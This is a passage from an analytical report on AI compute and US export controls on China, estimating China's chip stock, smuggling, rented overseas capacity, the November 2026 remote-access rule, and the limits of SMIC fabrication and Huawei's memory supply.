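Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developers strengthen whatever worked, which can raise its ability without changing the loss from the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, but that measured ability had not sped up as much.

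Harithas expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and Amodei expected AGI to need millions. Both were extrapolating from the rate at which companies had been scaling up. Neither could know whether that growth would continue or whether it would lead to AGI.

### What a frontier model took in 2026

The computing power used for training runs may not have kept rising. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan argued that improved algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than extra compute.

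China has more than enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the run would take about 29,000 H100s for that long. China probably has around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, counting smuggled, licensed and domestically made chips, so the run would occupy less than 2% of them. Even if China had only half that many, the share would be under 4%. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on nearly as many chips, 25,000, though they were older and slower.

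The number needs some care, because "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so that doesn't need to be added. But a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that its successor might take 1.5 × 10^27. The first run would need about 87,000 H100s for 100 days, or 5% of China's stock, and the second about 430,000, or 26%. Nesov based his guesses on prices and chip speeds, and had just revised some of them downwards because of Kaplan's article.

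Anthropic had a motive for publishing the figure. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, used the disclosure to argue that laws should cover models trained with 10^25 operations or more, because a threshold of 10^26 misses capable ones. But Anthropic also campaigns for strict chip controls, and announcing that a frontier model needs so few chips hardly helps that campaign, which makes the figure easier to believe.

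If AGI required a larger run, of 10^28 operations, China would need 2.9 million H100s to finish it in 100 days, which is more chips than it has. It could still finish in about 170 days by using every chip in the country, if engineers could somehow link them all and nobody used them for anything else.

The first premise holds only if training AGI takes more computing power than China has but no more than the United States has. In 100 days, China's whole stock of chips could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, and America's, which is seven times the size, could perform about 4 × 10^28. If AGI takes less than the lower figure, a lack of chips for training won't stop China. If it takes more than the higher figure, the United States can't train it yet either. The range between the two figures covers less than one of the thirteen orders of magnitude that Cotra's estimates span.

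### Experiments, practice and running the model

A single training run uses only a small part of a laboratory's computing power, though, and a chip shortage does the most harm to the other uses.

The compute used in a model's final training run doesn't include the experiments needed to discover how to train it efficiently. The efficient methods behind Claude came from such experiments. Kaplan says a laboratory might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, but that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) lists experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material written by models) among the uses of compute. A Chinese laboratory that already knew the efficient methods would probably have enough compute to use them, but discovering them takes more.

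*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, tries to estimate how much limited computing power holds back AI research. In the group's model, a company gains a thousand times as many researchers, all of them AIs as productive as the best humans, but its progress speeds up only 25-fold because the new researchers have to share the same chips for testing ideas. The group adds that OpenAI was spending six times as much on compute as on staff. Nobody has been able to check the model against a real case, but the spending shows that OpenAI thought it was short of compute.

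Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power for a different reason. Every practice attempt requires running the model, and on a long task the model may run for hours to produce a single result of success or failure. This resembles the problem of slow feedback in Cotra's formula. If AGI requires practice at projects that take weeks, training could take far more computing power than it did in 2026, and estimates based on the low figures for current models would be too low.

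Running an AI system after it has been trained also takes computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working non-stop for a century. If, for illustration, each agent kept one H100 busy, the whole effort would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or a little over 1% of a 10^26 training run. China could easily supply the 10,000 chips.

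Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its*. Again assuming one H100 per agent, running them for a year would take nearly four times as many operations as a 10^26 run. That estimate covers only one company's internal use and excludes the computing power needed to serve customers.

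Carlsmith's brain estimate gives a rough idea of how much computing power AGI would need to run. If a human-level system needs 10^15 operations a second, China's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 40% of their peak could run about 680,000 of them at human speed. The low end of Carlsmith's main range would raise that number to 68 million, and the high end would cut it to 6,800. Amodei's imagined 100 million geniuses would take around 250 million H100s by the middle estimate, and more if they thought faster than people, as Amodei expects. No country has close to that many, but a country with seven times the chips could run seven times as many copies of the same model. The first premise is therefore stronger for running AGI than for training it.

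### One large project or a national total

National totals can overstate or understate China's position, because no laboratory has a whole country's chips. In the CSIS paper, Harithas argued that what matters is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. China does not need parity in total compute to do this, just as a country can deter an attack with fewer warheads than its enemy. Harithas thought China might keep up even as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

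AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, five times China's 15%. But Google, probably the best-supplied American company, had only about 15% of the world total, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips in a national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project would have 15 to 20%, or only 1.5 to 2 times as much. This is why the group's scenario puts China only three to six months behind.

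Pooling the stock at the end of 2026 in the same way would give one Chinese project about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is about 40 times the size of the runs Kaplan described.

Pooling China's chips for one training run would require Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to give up most of those they use to serve customers. Engineers would also struggle to combine the chips, which are a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei products spread across many places. China has had a national computing network since 2022, which Harithas compares to an electrical grid, but sharing spare capacity is much easier than making scattered machines work on one job. China's individual sites are still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's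 largest. American compute is also scattered, but it may not stay that way. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Harithas has some reason to expect that pooling will fail as the cost of entry rises. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, three of them without much success. If the minimum rises several-fold every year or two, a project that can barely afford the current generation of models will miss the next one unless its own supply of computing power grows as fast.

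Kaplan's figure fits poorly with this argument, at least as Harithas made it. The cost of competing seems to be rising mainly because of research and running models, while a single training run can stay the same size and still produce a better model. A follower can save on research by learning from the leader, which it could not do if the whole cost were in the final training run.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. This makes the next step hard for China to reach, but it also means that America's sevenfold advantage in compute puts it fewer steps ahead than it might seem. At the recent growth rate of about 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, a country with a seventh of the compute reaches a given level of capability about ten months later, provided that its own effective compute grows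 as quickly, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

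## How much computing power reaches China despite the controls

Despite the controls, Chinese companies get about 24% of their AI compute by renting chips abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. If the United States had closed both channels from the start and nothing had replaced them, China would have little more than half the compute it has.

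Up to the autumn of 2026, the controls therefore leaked too much to support the claim that they can prevent China from reaching artificial general intelligence. The leaks are still small enough to be consistent with the weaker claims that the controls delay China or preserve America's lead, because they have replaced only part of the computing power China lost, and China still has much less than America. The new rule on rented computing may close much of the larger leak if Washington enforces it.

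### Chips bought before each ban

China's oldest foreign chips are ones it bought legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had obtained by any route. The main legal purchases were these:

| Nvidia chip | Sold to China until | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
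| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

Adding some AMD chips brings the total to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most certain figure on the subject, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The total understates the H20s' value for inference. It also slightly overstates the computing power of the old chips, because ChinaTalk didn't subtract those that have burnt out.

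Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit under a threshold in the export rules, and these chips supplied more than four-fifths of the legal total. So most of this stock resulted from how Washington wrote its rules, and very little came from hoarding before the first ban.

### The H200 licences

Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If these were Nvidia H200s or AMD's somewhat faster equivalent, the licences could have brought China at least 900,000 H100-equivalents, about twice what it had bought legally in all the years before.

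But a licence only permits a sale. The chips still have to pass Chinese customs, and Beijing in effect blocked them. In April, ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and seemed to be stuck in "regulatory limbo". Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China had done much the same with the H20 in 2025. The likely motive in both cases is to keep Chinese buyers for Chinese chips. The American terms may also have held back sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says that the easier licensing policy appears to apply to chips that first enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff there.

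Chinese companies plainly wanted the chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the e-commerce company Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese customs officers could not block them. Washington had approved chips for China, where Beijing would stop them, but ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS returned all the applications for Southeast Asia without acting on them.

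China's chip shortage is due partly to American policy and partly to Beijing's decision to block licensed chips. Beijing could reverse that decision at any time, provided the licences remained valid. The block suggests that China's leaders either think they have enough compute from other sources or care more about building up their own chip industry than about the next year or two of AI. A government that thought AGI was close and that chips would determine who got it would not behave this way.

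### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Nobody keeps accounts of smuggled chips, so estimates start from known cases. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China at the time, and the top of the range would be most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list about 157,000 chips that had allegedly been diverted or gone missing in 2024 and 2025, with computing power equal to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. One is the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro, and the other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia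 processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, and assumed that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, with 25% as the middle value. The middle value draws on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

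The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators detect is a guess. Assuming 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI used this method to estimate a total of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

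The second method starts with the market inside China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of controlled chips, so dealers can be fairly open. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added a little for buyers who arranged their own imports. A dealer might sell anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly picked a random value for each unknown from its plausible range and calculated the total. The median result was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

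The two methods roughly agree, but they may not be independent. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in about three months, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers. Some of those servers may be the ones in the indictment, so both methods may be counting some of the same machines. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, which gave a narrower range than either method alone. Because the evidence may overlap, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

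Earlier estimates are lower, but they are a weak check because they draw on one another. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed from the same model for its dealer estimate. New evidence can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

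IFP's 22% is in line with this. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, so 22% would be about a million. That is roughly 350,000 more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips are also less useful to a laboratory than the same number of legal ones. Many dealers handle orders of a few hundred chips at a time, which suits a company serving models to customers better than one planning a large training run. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it was unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

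### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, and two other people associated with the company. Reuters reports that prosecutors accuse them of scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China.

According to the indictment, the defendants directed a second company to order the servers. That company could not store or use so many, and brokers who worked closely with the defendants sent most of them on to China. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million got there in April and May 2025, just after Washington stopped sales of the H20.

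In December 2025 an American export-control officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on the servers. The officer was shown dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. The visit still helped the prosecution, according to Mint, and the case is continuing.

If the charges are true, the servers travelled as ordinary freight, with a plausible buyer on the paperwork, so chip smuggling is not limited to what people can carry in suitcases. That matters for large systems such as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which Huang once pointed out weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the second company long before the public heard of the case, so investigators may know about other large cases that researchers' estimates leave out.

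### Renting chips abroad

Renting was simpler because no chips had to cross a Chinese border. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at about a million H100-equivalents, which was more than a third of China's total and its largest source. In November, using a new model, it estimated the share at roughly a fifth. The share fell because the method changed and the rest of China's stock grew. Rented compute seems to have increased to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

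Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, and ChinaTalk thinks their tenants are probably Chinese. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported that IFP expected the rented pool to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

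The time signals take to travel between China and the data centre probably matters little for large training runs on these chips. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they are all in the same place, and the engineers in Beijing only send instructions and read the results. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese laboratories could use the chips for such runs because of the delay. A reader objected that it should hardly matter, and thought that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

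ChinaTalk's November article takes the opposite view from its April one. Rented chips sit in large, modern clusters, so they make up about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, compared with a fifth of all Chinese compute. The article cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could not have bought those chips legally, so they must have rented or smuggled them.

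### The November 2026 rule

Reports give several dates for the rule that restricts this trade. BIS (2026) dated its announcement November 15. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text for public inspection on November 16, and the rule was published and took effect on November 19.

Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the National Law Review, the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26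 operations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training project.

The limit applies across data centres that are linked to share work. It would therefore cover a Chinese company that rented 700 chips in each of fifty places for a single training run, because the run would have to link the sites. Splitting up the chips would work better for inference, where each site can serve its own users.

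Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that those without one may "face future export restrictions". It will decide applications case by case. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier can clear up the doubt first.

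The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers smuggling from these countries a particular risk. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A separate part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make chips they designed, which had been another way around the controls.

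The restrictions on remote access have two important gaps. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips located in the United States, because those chips have not been exported, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Companies also need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which pick videos or products to show someone. This exemption covers systems used exclusively for recommendations and excludes any that can generate new content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

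The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rented computing, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a new law. An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate, but the House has passed it again, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Despite its earlier advice, BIS now says that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of those who had been renting it to them.

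### Will the rule bind, or turn rented chips into smuggled ones?

The rule will probably restrict the trade. The visible part is concentrated in a few huge data centres, which inspectors can easily find. Their owners also have a lot to lose, since a data centre that cannot buy new Nvidia chips has little future. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the developer Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Mint's source said Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing.

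Some operators had prepared for this by writing contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American rules changed. They can also look for other customers. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

The US is also adding inspectors. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers worldwide, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It should have 20 by the end of 2026, and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. That is still a small number for a trade worth billions of dollars, but a few officers are enough to watch three sites in Johor.

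The case against the rule is that it could lead to smuggling, since the chips are already in Southeast Asia. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. Chinese laboratories would want those chips because they would have just lost their rented supply.

The exemption for recommender systems could also undo much of the rule. DayOne, which runs two of the three big Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, presumably ByteDance. ByteDance uses a lot of computing power to recommend videos, and it also trains advanced AI models. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that the exemption could become a huge loophole if BIS reads it broadly.

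BIS may not want to interpret the rule strictly. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling an earlier crackdown, and President Trump had just helped Huang return to Nvidia.

Even so, smuggling is unlikely to make up for the whole loss. On IFP's figures, it would have to more than double, from 22% to 46% of China's present supply, while more officers were looking for it. If the rule instead ended three-quarters of the renting and smugglers got a third of those chips into China, China would lose 18% of its compute and get 6% back. Both fractions are invented, but the share smuggled would have to be very high before the rule achieved nothing. The exemption and weak enforcement are bigger dangers, because either could let China keep renting the chips where they are. ChinaTalk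 estimates that for each additional tenth of the rented compute the rule stops, China's supply of compute for advanced training would be set back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

### China's total, and why the ratios differ

Estimates of China's total compute are uncertain mainly because smuggled and rented chips make up so much of it. In April, ChinaTalk estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models got nearly the same number. By October, IFP's estimate was 4.6 million, and it expected 8.8 million in 2027.

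Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure for April falls to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and IFP's for October to about 3.5 million. A Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so this would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, between the other two figures, if the official was counting 16-bit operations, and half that if they were 8-bit.

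An estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2026 is therefore probably too low. With 2.6 to 3.5 million, China could finish a training run of 10^28 operations in about 80 to 110 days instead of 170, if it used every chip. This slightly weakens the argument that China lacks the chips to train AGI.

Published comparisons between China and the United States vary even more than these totals, largely because they compare different things. One set of numbers is enough to calculate most of the published ratios. The table uses ChinaTalk's April count for China and Epoch AI's figures for the world (20 million H100-equivalents) and the United States (72% of the world total).

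| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| US chips to all the compute Chinese companies can use, including rented | 5 to 1 |
| The world's chips to all the compute Chinese companies can use | 7 to 1 |
| US chips to chips inside China | 8 to 1 |
| US chips to chips inside China, without smuggled ones | 10 or 11 to 1 |
| The world's chips to chips inside China | 11 to 1 |

Only three of the five ratios compare the United States with China, and those three range from 5 to more than 10. Epoch AI's own ratio of about 7 to 1 compares the two countries' shares of the world's computing power.

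Sources disagree about what IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 measures. ServerNews describes it as the American advantage in compute for training, while 80,000 Hours describes it as the advantage in total AI computing power. The first is more likely, because sixteen times IFP's total for China would be 74 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Epoch AI had counted in the world by the spring. A higher ratio for training would also make sense if Chinese companies have to use a larger share of their scarce chips to serve customers.

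Comparisons of a single year's production show a wider gap. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships that year. This comparison excludes the computing power China rents, smuggles in or already owns, so it is a poor measure of how much a Chinese laboratory has today.

### What outsiders cannot see

Better research could narrow some of these ranges, but private companies hold some of the necessary facts. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would say. Smaller cloud companies are even harder to assess. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking these companies for capacity, but could not tell how many of the companies had agreed.

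Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a chip is being used for, because the same servers can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. The recommender exemption depends on telling these uses apart, so BIS will have to rely largely on what the data centre's operator and tenant report.

Finding out where the chips are would be easier than finding out who is renting them. Nvidia has built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. The company has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory, but Congress may include such a requirement in its annual defence bill in December 2026. Location checks would detect a server that had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but would not show who was renting one that had stayed in Johor.

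## Whether Chinese-made chips can replace imported ones

For the rest of this decade, Chinese-made chips will probably replace only a small part of the computing power that the controls keep out of China. Epoch AI estimates that the output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory.

That makes the third premise fairly secure as a claim about who has more compute, but weaker as a claim about what China can build. Nvidia's output keeps growing, while AGI may take a fixed amount of compute, which Chinese factories could eventually supply even if they still produced only a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

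### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon disc, called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and focus it through a thin layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML can't sell its EUV machines to China, so SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, has to use DUV machines.

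One DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for a modern processor. To bring them closer, a factory prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a second material, then etches the coating away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge. When it removes the ridges, two thin walls remain where each one stood, which halves the spacing. The factory can use those walls as new ridges and halve the spacing again.

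Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip to see how SMIC made it on N+3, China's most advanced process. The smallest parts of the chip's transistors are about 32 nanometres apart, a quarter of the 128-nanometre spacing that SMIC apparently printed. SMIC also seems to have needed to halve the spacing of the finest wires twice, while TSMC's comparable process, N6, needs to halve it only once.

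The method works well enough for SMIC's N+3 process to pack about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6. But N6 is several generations old, and the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Each extra exposure also adds masks and steps, and each step can introduce a defect or a slight misalignment with the layer below. An industry official told The Korea Herald that "the economics simply don't work" if a factory needs several exposures to match one EUV exposure (*Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*).

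SMIC still has some room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner think its next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but more of the wiring would then need the double round of patterning. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than that level before the end of the decade.

### Why large chips suffer most

Yield is the share of dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. If defects land at random, it falls exponentially with size:

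yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

A manufacturing process that is good enough for phone chips can still produce few working data-centre chips, because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work, and the best AI chips are close to that size.

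Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by using smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 uses two of about 400. At the defect rate from the phone example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. SMIC would then get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, though each chip is smaller.

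SMIC keeps its yields secret. The bank Mizuho put the figure for the 910C at about 30%, according to TechNode (2025). Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. TechInsights predicted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that low yields would keep SMIC's N+3 process from being viable for AI chips, but Huawei is using it for the Ascend 950. A yield of 26% makes chips expensive, which matters less when the government is willing to help pay for them.

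Estimates of China's factory capacity are just as uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put the whole country's advanced capacity at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

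A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 26% yield, about 36 of them work, enough for 18 Ascend 950s, so even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for more than four million chips a year. SMIC also has to use some of those wafers for Huawei's phone processors. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, so something other than wafers must be limiting production.

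A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, is reportedly starting to make 7nm chips. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that it should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to, and they point out that sanctions on SMIC alone will be less effective as the knowledge spreads.

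### Memory is the tightest limit

Huawei's most severe shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its main Chinese supplier is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which has started making HBM3, the generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Good yields are hard to reach because HBM is built in stacked layers, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack had an 82% chance of working, only about a fifth of the stacks would work.

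No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as late as November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT has reportedly begun early trial production of the next version, HBM3E.

Huawei has got by on foreign memory. In the last months of 2024, before the American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026, and estimates that year's production like this:

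| Huawei chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips have no HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request. That stage needs a lot of calculation but relatively little fetching of data from memory. Generating the answer needs much more fetching, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

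The shortage has also raised prices. Prices of Chinese AI chips rose 20% to 50% within two months in 2026, according to the Russian technology site CNews, citing Reuters. Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT. At the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, it offers about six times as much.

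The 1.5 million chips together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 2026 output has that of about 23 million. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 leaves out foreign memory. Huawei then makes about a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia makes nearly a hundred million. Epoch AI splits the gap between them into two parts:

gap in compute = (gap in usable memory) × (gap in compute per gigabyte of memory)

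Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's estimated lead in total computing power for 2026 is nearly 200 to 1 (73 times the memory × 2.7 times the calculation per gigabyte). For 2028 it is about 100 to 1 (11 × 9). CXMT's expansion narrows the memory gap considerably, but Nvidia's newer chips do far more calculation with each gigabyte. Smuggling would still leave Huawei far behind. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, but its share in 2028 is still only about 3%.

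The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly estimated Huawei's computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In 2025 the US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, as AI Frontiers noted. Epoch AI now puts the number at 800,000. Much of the difference probably comes from chip dies that TSMC made for a shell company, which passed them to Huawei. Huawei can't count on getting more that way.

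The longer forecast is less favorable to the controls. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's production in that single year would be about three or four times all the compute that the Institute for Progress thought China had in October 2026. A training run of 10^28 operations, a hundred times larger than the ones Anthropic described in December 2026, would need at most a quarter of those chips for 100 days.

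### What Huawei can do with the chips it has

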